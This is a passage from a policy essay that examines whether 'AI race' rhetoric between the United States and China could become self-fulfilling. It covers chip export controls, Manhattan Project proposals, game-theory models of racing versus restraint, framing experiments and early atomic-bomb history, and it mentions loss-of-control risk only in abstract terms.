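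These arguments would apply to a developer in any country. To use them against China in particular, an advocate has to believe that Americans will use the time better, or that a Chinese lead would be dangerous for some other reason.

Amodei emphasised the danger of a Chinese lead in a January 2025 essay, written just after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors. He rejected the view that R1 proved the chip controls had failed, arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in the price of training and that the company had still needed a lot of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. Both the United States and China would have such systems if China could get that many chips. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have them for a while, and "a temporary lead could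 be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI.

That argument was mainly about military and economic power. Amodei put more weight on having time for caution in "We Must Pace the Frontier", his September 2026 call for slower development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should keep their lead as large as possible "to give us the breathing room we need".

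However, a lead can't fully serve both safety and dominance. If American developers are six months ahead and spend five of those months on safety, they have a one-month lead left. Someone who wants lasting dominance will object to every month spent. Amodei's two essays are consistent only if the lead is large enough that some of it remains after the safety work, or if he would accept a smaller advantage over China for the sake of safety.

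Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before America could slow down. Several had told her that stricter controls would make the country more comfortable with pacing AI development, but none had a clear answer. From the policies they supported, she inferred that their real answer was "the larger, the better". Sullivan's phrase, "as large a lead as possible", has the same problem, because no lead would ever satisfy it.

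Amodei could fairly reply that he doesn't need a threshold, because a country can use whatever lead it has to slow down. His own call for a slower pace is evidence that he meant it. But a company can't commit the government to doing so. In the same month, Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, even though the controls had been in place for almost four years. If officials are unwilling to use the lead, helping to widen it does little for safety.

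The controls may also fail to produce much of a lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that chip smuggling is apparently widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. It blames both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a geopolitical prize to withhold or bargain with, and says their inconsistency has produced "the worst of both worlds". The controls raised the cost of AI development in China, but also encouraged Chinese developers to do more with less computing power.

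The value of strict chip controls depends on when superintelligence is coming. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, such controls may achieve little without a clear path to superintelligence, while cutting American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market. When Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Sullivan said that "we are literally handing away our advantage". Timing helps reconcile these positions. Delaying China by a year matters a great deal if the decisive moment is two years away, but if it is twenty years away, China has time to build its own chip industry and American suppliers would have lost the sales for nothing.

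Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling more chips, while Anthropic has one in the controls it supports, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra (2025), who now works on national security policy at Anthropic, argued in Senate testimony in December 2025 that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order, and that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Amodei was in Washington the same week to repair relations with the White House. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, gave one point of agreement with Trump as "the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race", which is explicit race language from a company whose stated aim is safety.

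### Withholding chips while asking for cooperation

Safety advocates also want agreements with China, which some critics think is incompatible with treating AI as a race. Writing for the Internet Governance Project in August 2026, Milton Mueller describes two stories about AI. One is that AI might escape human control, so governments should slow down together, and the other is that AI is a race against an adversary, so America should speed up alone. Mueller complains that many of the most powerful people in AI want to believe both.

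Mueller's main example is a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,324 employees of AI companies signed. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Mueller points out that the effort would require China's help. He finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance" than that of Anthropic, which he says supported the letter but which also wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of copying its models.

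Mueller is right that the policies work against each other, but "incoherent" is too strong. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for four decades, while Washington and Moscow signed several treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Rivals often negotiate while trying to gain an advantage, and some hope the advantage will get them better terms.

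Some advocates have tried to make the restriction part of the offer. In "Chips for Peace", a 2024 Lawfare article, Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep countries outside the arrangement from undercutting it. Amodei's entente strategy also includes an offer. A scheme like O'Keefe's answers Mueller best if China can join on the same terms as everyone else. If the real purpose is to keep China behind permanently, Chinese officials have no reason to help it succeed.

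There is little evidence on whether controls damage cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that they have affected US-China cooperation on AI, although American and Chinese researchers still work together more than those of any other pair of countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and warns that America's aggressive approach could wreck progress towards a global safety framework. But the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a year and a half after the first controls, and *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi were expected to continue their dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The controls evidently don't prevent the two governments from meeting, though they may still prevent them from agreeing to anything demanding.

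Anthropic also can't decide how far export controls extend. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to two of the company's own models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Mueller sees this as a consequence of linking AI to national security. Once officials think of AI models as strategic assets, they want to control who uses them, including the customers of companies that encouraged this view.

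### From a project for safety to a project for winning

Some people first invoked the Manhattan Project as a way to stop a race. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, published "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in Politico in May 2023. He wanted the government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety measures. Companies would train the most dangerous models in highly secure government data centres. One of his aims was to forestall the arms race between the companies.

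Hammond isn't a safety advocate in the sense used here, because his think tank works on technology and economic policy in general, but his proposal was about safety. The race that worried him was also between American companies, which Congress can order to cooperate.

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", published a year later, instead presented the national project as a way to beat China. He predicted that the American government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or protect it from Chinese spies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

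Aschenbrenner is the hardest of these writers to classify, but he is probably best described as a former safety researcher who had become an advocate of winning the race. At OpenAI he had worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and he gave safety as one of his reasons for wanting a large lead. He argued that a close race was the most dangerous kind, and that the leader could give up some of its lead at the critical moment to do extra safety work. But his essay was at least as much about national power, and he soon started a fund that invests in the build-out he had recommended.

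Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to study the security implications of trade with China, not to advocate for AI safety. In November 2024 the commission proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme for AI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department to give AI the highest priority for supplies. The commission made the Manhattan Project comparison without Hammond's concern for making AI safe.

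The Commission would not have needed Hammond or Aschenbrenner to suggest the Manhattan Project comparison. The project is the first thing many Americans think of when they want the government to build something quickly, and Altman was already using the comparison in 2015. The order of events and the similar vocabulary are therefore not enough to show that safety advocates gave the idea to people who wanted a race.

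In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a large state programme whose stated purpose is to speed up science. Its founding order described a race for technological dominance and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the order, the Department of Energy would connect its supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research, but the order did not set out to build AGI.

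In June 2026 the government moved closer to Hammond's idea of supervising companies. In Executive Order 14409, it asked developers to give federal agencies access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order described this as voluntary, but Mueller reports that critics doubted it was, because a company that refused might face retaliation or lose customers. Private companies would still build the models, and the government would review them after training, whereas Hammond wanted it involved during training.

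### Does a crash programme defeat itself?

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in "China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race", published soon after the recommendation, that the Commission's report did not show that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. A commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to the head of the defence contractor Palantir and later became an under secretary of state.

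Lovely's criticism damages the Commission's case because the Commission proposed a race with China specifically. If China isn't racing, a public American crash programme is one of the likelier things to make it start. The Commission's defenders could answer that proof of a Chinese effort might come too late, and that a rich country can afford to insure itself against a surprise. But that argument would justify spending on intelligence about Chinese AI well before it would justify a race.

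Katzke and Futerman grant the racers much more than Lovely does. Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, so this is a dispute within the safety community as well as an attack on hawks. They accept the assumptions behind the case for a national superintelligence project and try to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and other states know it.
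2. For this to be true, the technology must improve very suddenly and be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. If it improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene.
3. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished.
4. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. They are most likely to lose control when AI improves very fast, and a race leaves them less time to prepare.
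5. If they kept control, the few people directing the system would have more power than courts, elections or a legislature could check. An American victory might end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

These are the same three dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later listed, and a state that wanted to win would have to get past each in turn. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected the other side to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known in game theory as an assurance game or a stag hunt. Inspections that let each side check that the other is holding back would solve it.

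The argument about war is especially hard for racers to answer. Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which a rival might not attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but the racers assume that it does. The project might be secret, but its data centres would be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race must be close, and America might lose. So China would have the most reason to strike if America had the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for the sake of safety.

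Aschenbrenner's partial answer was that America could use a clear lead to offer China a deal, promising to share the peaceful benefits of AI and not to interfere in China's affairs. A government that was sure to lose might well accept, but only if it believed that the winner would keep the promise after gaining the power to break it. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would not reassure the Chinese Communist Party, and Katzke and Futerman cite that phrase as a reason for America's adversaries to worry.

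Advocates of racing have better answers to the last part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. That description fits a secret government programme reasonably well, but it fits less well when the most capable models are commercial products that companies train and run in the same kinds of data centre. Someone who distrusts China can agree that both countries would be better off holding back and still refuse to do so, because nobody can tell whether China is holding back too.

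Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply to people who want a general technological advantage over China but don't expect superintelligence to decide everything at once. They thought this was still the dominant view in American politics in 2024. That view would justify most of the chip controls, though on grounds of ordinary military advantage.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, rejects a Manhattan Project for AI but accepts that states are rivals in developing it. Of the three, only Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a safety advocate. Schmidt and Wang had both done a lot to spread race language, but all three argued that a state project to build superintelligence would provoke the countermeasures it was supposed to make unnecessary, because rivals would try to stop America from gaining the means to dominate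 them or losing control of what it had built.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to seize sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. This threat was meant to stop any state from trying. The paper also called for strict control of advanced chips, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and for building more chips and drones in America. It therefore supported hard competition in almost everything except the pursuit of sole control of superintelligence.

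Both papers start from the expectation that a rival would attack a superintelligence project, but Katzke and Futerman treat this as a reason for inspections, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. For the threat to work, each government has to know roughly which activities will bring an attack. That would be easier if all the work happened in one national laboratory. When several companies are improving their models every few months, it is hard to tell which training run counts as one of those activities, and a government that guesses wrong might bomb a data centre that was only being used to improve a chatbot.

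## Whether a label can change what rivals do: models and experiments

If Katzke and Futerman are right that the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a speech could help start a race just by changing what one government expects of the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this would happen.

Suppose two countries are developing AI, and each can either be careful or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one country, with higher numbers being better. The other country's payoffs follow the same pattern.

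| | Its rival is careful | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 1 |

The two countries are in an assurance game, in which both do best if both are careful. A country that races against a careful rival gains a lead but makes a disaster more likely, so it ends up slightly worse off than if it had been careful too. A country does worst if it is careful while its rival races.

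Neither country knows what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that one country's officials assign to the rival racing. On average, being careful is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, which is 4 − 4*p*. Racing is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, which is 3 − 2*p*. Racing is worth more on average only if *p* is more than one half.

Suppose the officials first put *p* at 0.3. Being careful is worth 2.8 and racing is worth 2.4, so they are careful. Then they spend a year hearing that the rival is determined to win, and they raise *p* to 0.6. Being careful is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they race. The rival's plans and the payoffs have not changed. But when the rival sees them racing, it does better to race too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The officials' belief was wrong when they formed it, but they made it true by acting on it. Both countries end up with 1 when they could have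 had 4, and the officials may never discover their mistake, since they expected the rival to race.

Talk has this effect only if it moves *p* past one half. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 worries officials more but leaves them careful, and a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change their decision because they were already racing. Many speeches could therefore have no effect on the decision before one changes it, which would make the influence of race talk hard to detect. Reassurance can lead officials to choose caution, but only before the race has started or if both countries stop together, because a country that stops alone gets 0.

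If racing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5 − 4*p* and being careful is still worth 4 − 4*p*, so racing is better by 1 whatever the officials believe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who expect the rival to be careful will race to take advantage of it, and officials who expect it to race will race to protect themselves. Race talk can therefore make itself true by changing beliefs about a rival in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

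But talk can also change the payoffs, or at least what officials think they are. Persuading officials that AI is a prize that decides everything may raise the payoff they expect from racing against a careful rival from 3 to 5, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Talk can also make coming second seem worse. If being careful against a racer is worth −2 instead of 0, racing becomes the better choice once *p* is more than one quarter. Officials who put *p* at 0.3 will then race, even though their opinion of the rival hasn't changed. A president who has promised voters a victory will also be hurt politically by holding back, whatever AI turns out to be worth.

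### Which game is it?

Most public arguments for racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not the speakers use the term. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited a plan, announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

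Katja Grace had already rejected this way of thinking in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay for Time. She argued, as Tegmark later did about a suicide race, that the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move even for a selfish player. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that he himself could probably sprint more carefully than Bob.

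The man on the ice is in an assurance game if he would walk as long as he trusted Bob to walk too. Grace wrote that whether AI has this structure depends on several things, including how much safer it is to go slower, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. She also noted that the payoffs for the people in charge can differ from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved, and she thought that talk of an arms race strengthened their belief that they had to pursue their own interests.

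Grace returned to this point in 2026 with an analogy about chess. A room full of champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they have misunderstood the tournament. The difference between racing and having good reason to race matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss coordinating with rivals. Both arguments require that racing be in the rivals' interest, not just that the rivals are going fast.

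Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out conditions for each game. Despite the title of their RAND report, they found a prisoner's dilemma only in some cases. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

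(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival doesn't. It equals the increase in the country's chance of being first multiplied by the benefit of being first. For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from a half to three quarters, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the gain is 2. If the shared cost is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the cost is 3, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game above. Each country would rather keep to the baseline if the other does, but it should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

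In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. That result depends on their acknowledged assumption that one country accelerating causes the full risk, so a second adds none by joining it. Suppose instead that the cost is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do. With the other numbers as before, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 1 by keeping to the baseline and 0 by accelerating. It should then hold back whatever it hears about its rival, and race talk could not be self-fulfilling.

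The expected timing of AGI also matters. Abraham and colleagues extended the model to many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round and end the game, and until then countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose accelerating gains a country 2 and costs it 1, so that it would accelerate if there were only one round. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, both countries can still keep to the baseline, provided that this earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If that chance is only 10 percent, the difference has to be at least 9. People who say that AGI is imminent may therefore weaken the case for restraint even if they never mention China.

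Careful countries may not earn more in the meantime. Companies that release products faster usually expect to earn more, and if they are right, AGI being far off supports restraint less than this example suggests. Two countries can also sustain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently should the other cheat, but only if each can detect the other's cheating.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when pausing would be in a country's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, and a third is Dung, who had argued against racing the year before. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, and that a country that pauses and still wins has no chance of losing control. They measure the harm of losing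 control relative to the benefit of winning safely.

For two evenly matched enemies that are fairly confident superintelligence can be built, their formulas give the following results:

| How bad losing control is, as a multiple of how good a safe win is | What each country should do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Do what it expects the other to do |
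| More than about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

A speech about the rival's plans could start or prevent a race only in the middle range, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust. The winner's advantage partly reflects how hostile the countries are, and if it falls by 30 percent, the limits of this range drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Race talk that makes the two countries more hostile would raise the limits again, so that a danger that had been great enough to make restraint possible would no longer be enough.

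The model also covers the case where one country is well ahead. The leader may then pause because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the other country gambles on overtaking it. Neither country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talk about intentions would have no effect, though talk about the size of the prize still could.

Roussel and colleagues recognise that leaders act on how great they think the danger is, and argue that governments have become more worried about it. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the new AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked the order and made winning the race official policy. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries know how great the danger is, and leave differences in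 belief for later work. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption. These models are therefore more useful for showing when beliefs would matter than how talk changes them.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, uses a simpler model in which whoever builds superintelligence either controls it and wins or loses control and dooms everyone. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of doom reaches 50 percent, when it becomes an assurance game. If doom is nine times as bad, the change happens at 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at one percent. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects.

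One reader of the post doubted that leaders would see doom as so much worse than winning, because a leader might hope that superintelligence would let him live more or less forever. Winning would then be worth far more to him than to his country. This is a version of Grace's point about Meta and Microsoft.

The post is right that, in its model, fear of what a rival would do if it won can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still cause a race. In the first example above, making second place worth −2 instead of 0 still left an assurance game, but it halved the suspicion needed to make racing worthwhile. A politician can therefore encourage a race by describing life under a Chinese superintelligence, without persuading anyone that China is likely to build it.

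The models are more consistent with each other than their titles suggest. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is unlikely or bearable will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it is likely and terrible enough will see an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding up the risks over time could create conditions for cooperation. Nobody knows the actual payoffs for the United States and China, so the models can't show which game the two countries are in.

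Judging by the models, people who warn about AI may turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game if they convince both governments that losing control would be terrible. That would make restraint possible, but restraint would then depend on trust, so claims about what the other side is planning would become more dangerous.

### Players who copy success

The models described so far assume that countries calculate their choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked for others. A later version of the work starts by applying the Thomas theorem to belief in an AI race.

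In the model, players need a certain number of steps to reach supremacy in some area of AI. A safe player loses some payoff at each step and moves at normal speed. An unsafe player avoids that loss and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains. It may also get caught and earn nothing for that round. The fastest player collects a small benefit at each step and a very large prize at the end. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players, who could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

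When the prize is close, the results depend mostly on the unsafe player's speed, *s*, and its risk of a setback, *r*. The population is better off with everyone safe than with everyone unsafe if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, but players come to prefer safety only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe players move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these limits are 33 percent and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, everyone is better off being unsafe, and above 78 percent, players learn to be safe on their own. In between, everyone would be better off being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulators should intervene there. Elsewhere, they argue, regulation would either do no good or prevent useful innovation.

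Both games described above fall within the dilemma zone. The payoffs below are for two different risks in that zone and ignore the small benefits. Each figure is a share of the prize, adjusted for how fast the player gets it and for the chance of losing it.

| The player and its rival | 60 percent risk of a setback | 70 percent risk of a setback |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 0.60 | 0.45 |
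| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When the risk is 60 percent, a player does better to be unsafe whatever its rival does. At 70 percent, it does better to be safe if its rival is safe, but an 18 percent chance that the rival will be unsafe is enough to make it switch. At 90 percent, that chance would have to be more than 80 percent. Race talk would therefore most affect players who face a risk just large enough to make them want to cooperate.

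When more than two teams compete, the dilemma zone grows until teams no longer learn to be safe on their own. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. This suggests that a contest between many companies would be harder to calm than one between two governments, although a legislature can regulate companies.

When supremacy is a long way off, the benefits earned along the way matter more than the prize, and safe players do much better. Players who copy their opponents do especially well when regulators rarely catch anyone, because an unsafe opponent can take advantage of them only once. In a companion paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) concluded from this that advertising AGI as about to arrive might speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. They wrote that their results supported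 the view that rhetoric and framing could strongly influence the race.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the model doesn't fully support it. The simulation fixes the number of steps to the prize, and the players don't hear or believe anything about that number. Applying the result to rhetoric requires assuming that developers who wrongly think AGI is close will behave like developers for whom it is close. They probably will for a while. But the simulated players learn from results, and real developers who kept cutting corners for a prize that never came might eventually learn to stop.

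### The same game under another name

Experiments can test the models' assumption that words change what people expect of each other. In the best-known study, *The name of the game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. One experiment used Stanford undergraduates, and another used Israeli military pilots and their instructors. Half of each group were told they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and the other half the "Community Game", with identical rules and payoffs.

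Players were more willing to cooperate in the Community Game, both in the first round and over the whole game. The name affected their behavior far more than people had predicted. Some of those predictions relied on the players' reputations, which did not distinguish the players who cooperated from those who didn't. This might be a warning to officials who are sure they can predict a rival from its character, although pilots and students are easier to misjudge than governments that analysts have studied for decades.

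In theory, a player in a prisoner's dilemma should defect whatever she expects the other player to do, so the game's name shouldn't matter. It probably mattered because the payoffs were a prisoner's dilemma only in points or money, and the players cared about other things too. Many people dislike being cheated and also dislike cheating someone who has trusted them. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator than take advantage of her, which makes the game an assurance game.

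That limits what we can infer about AI from the experiment. A student may feel guilty about betraying another student. If realists are right, a government feels no such guilt about a rival, and a name will influence it only if the real payoffs already make restraint worthwhile. Company executives are somewhere in between. Many know each other and care about their reputations, but they also have duties to shareholders.

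Names could also make people want to be kind or competitive, regardless of what they expect from others. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this from an effect on beliefs (*Social framing effects*, 2012). They described a prisoner's dilemma in neutral terms except for its name, which was either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". When both players chose freely and at the same time, people cooperated more in the Community Game.

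When the researchers then let only one of the two players control her own action, the difference between the names disappeared. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, she should still have cooperated more when she heard it. The difference also disappeared when the players moved one after the other and the second could see what the first had done. Both results suggest that people use the name to guess what the other player will do, and that the name stops mattering when they have no need to guess.

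This is good evidence for the mechanism in the worked example, where talk changes a decision by changing *p*. The result for players who took turns also suggests that race talk should matter less for things governments can see their rivals do, such as building data centres or buying chips. It should matter more for things that are hard to see, such as how much testing a laboratory skips or what a secret military programme is for. If so, inspections would make both sides less sensitive to boasts and rumours, as well as helping them catch cheats.

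The experiment by Liberman and colleagues complicates this a little, because the name still mattered over the whole game even though players could learn from earlier rounds. Perhaps players who expected the worst defected in the first round, their partners retaliated, and both then had a real reason for distrust. The name would have influenced players only briefly, but the distrust that followed would have lasted, much as in a self-fulfilling prophecy.

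Later experiments have had less consistent results. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership (2020)* reported a repeated game in which one player moved first and the other followed. Players contributed more to the common good when the researchers called it the "Wall Street" game than when they called it the "Community" game, the opposite of the earlier finding. But the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected from others and what they thought others expected from them. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, which also had players contribute to a common fund, found mixed effects of framing. How much people cared about others and what they expected from others both predicted how much they gave, and the framing changed how strong those influences were.

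The evidence that names affect behavior by changing beliefs is stronger than the evidence that any particular name makes people competitive. "Wall Street" may suggest greed to one group and professionalism to another, and "race" could also have more than one meaning. A Chinese official who hears it might expect reckless American development, or might think of the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed fiercely but also signed a treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. The official might also take the word as a bid for a bigger budget.

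### From a laboratory to a government

Liberman and colleagues found the effect among military pilots as well as students, which slightly weakens the usual objection that students are poor stand-ins for a cabinet. Officers train to make decisions under pressure and are closer than undergraduates to the people who advise governments. The larger difference is that a pilot in an experiment decides alone, within minutes and with little at stake, whereas a government decides over months, through committees whose members have read different reports and want different things. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that has to think about the next presidential election and may do something that harms the country in the long term.

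In an experiment, both players also hear the same name for the game from someone with no interest in the outcome, and they have almost no other information. A Chinese official who hears an American senator describe a race knows that the senator is speaking to American voters, and can compare the speech with budgets, chip sales and intelligence reports. The label should therefore have a smaller effect outside the laboratory. The official who concluded that Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was a sales pitch was checking the label against other evidence, which a player in a laboratory cannot do.

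One reason to expect a larger effect outside the laboratory is that experimenters tell their players exactly what each outcome is worth, whereas governments can only estimate the value of reaching AGI first and the risk of losing control of it. Race talk can influence those estimates as well as beliefs about the rival, but experiments that fix the payoffs in advance can't measure its effect on the estimates.

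The experiments may be a better guide to companies than to countries. A few people at a laboratory can decide whether to release a model now or test it for another month, and they often have to decide quickly and without knowing what competitors have ready. Following Musk's early advice to OpenAI to overestimate its competitors would mean setting *p* too high. But executives also watch their competitors' products closely, and they learn more from a rival's new model than from a speech.

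Surveys of the public are even further removed from the decision. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The LessWrong post cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and two percent said too slowly. Seven months later, Speaker Johnson still ruled out a moratorium because of China. Elected officials evidently don't act directly on majorities like these, at least while most voters care more about other things.

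A survey experiment that showed some respondents a message about a race with China could find a large change in their answers and still be weak evidence about policy, because respondents face no consequences for their choice and aren't trying to predict how Beijing will respond to it. The experiment would be better evidence of whether politicians have something to gain from race talk. If the message makes voters favour more spending or fewer rules, a politician who wants those things has a reason to repeat it, and one who wants restraint has to answer it.

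Researchers could get closer to the real decision by recruiting serving officials and company executives. They could give all participants the same information about a rival's spending, chips and safety testing, tell half of them that they were in a race, and ask everyone how much testing they would give up. Before asking about testing, they could ask what participants expected the rival to do and how much they thought winning was worth, to see whether the word "race" had changed either answer. Participants would still know that their answers would not lead a real laboratory to skip a test.

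## Past arms programmes built on a mistaken belief in a race

Governments have had to decide whether to race a rival whose programme was hidden from them, and some of the secret papers behind their choices are now public. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022), a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, described two American cases for readers who worry about AI. In the 1940s, scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In the late 1950s, analysts urged it to build long-range missiles because they thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. Belfield argued that both groups were mistaken and that they mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

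He relied mostly on two books, Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. Declassified records support much of his account but also correct it in places. Three questions about each case need separate answers:

1. Was the belief that the rival was racing false?
2. Did the belief make the believer go faster?
3. Did the rival then race because the believer had?

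The belief is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if all three answers are yes.

### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Then he began to fear that Germany, where scientists had first split a heavy atom, would build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilárd had helped write. The American government did little until October 1941, when Roosevelt approved an atomic programme after British scientists had pressed the Americans and offered to share their research. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American national output.

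At first the fear was reasonable, because the two countries' research had reached a similar stage. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America would have any. He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that its physicists knew what he knew and might have started earlier.

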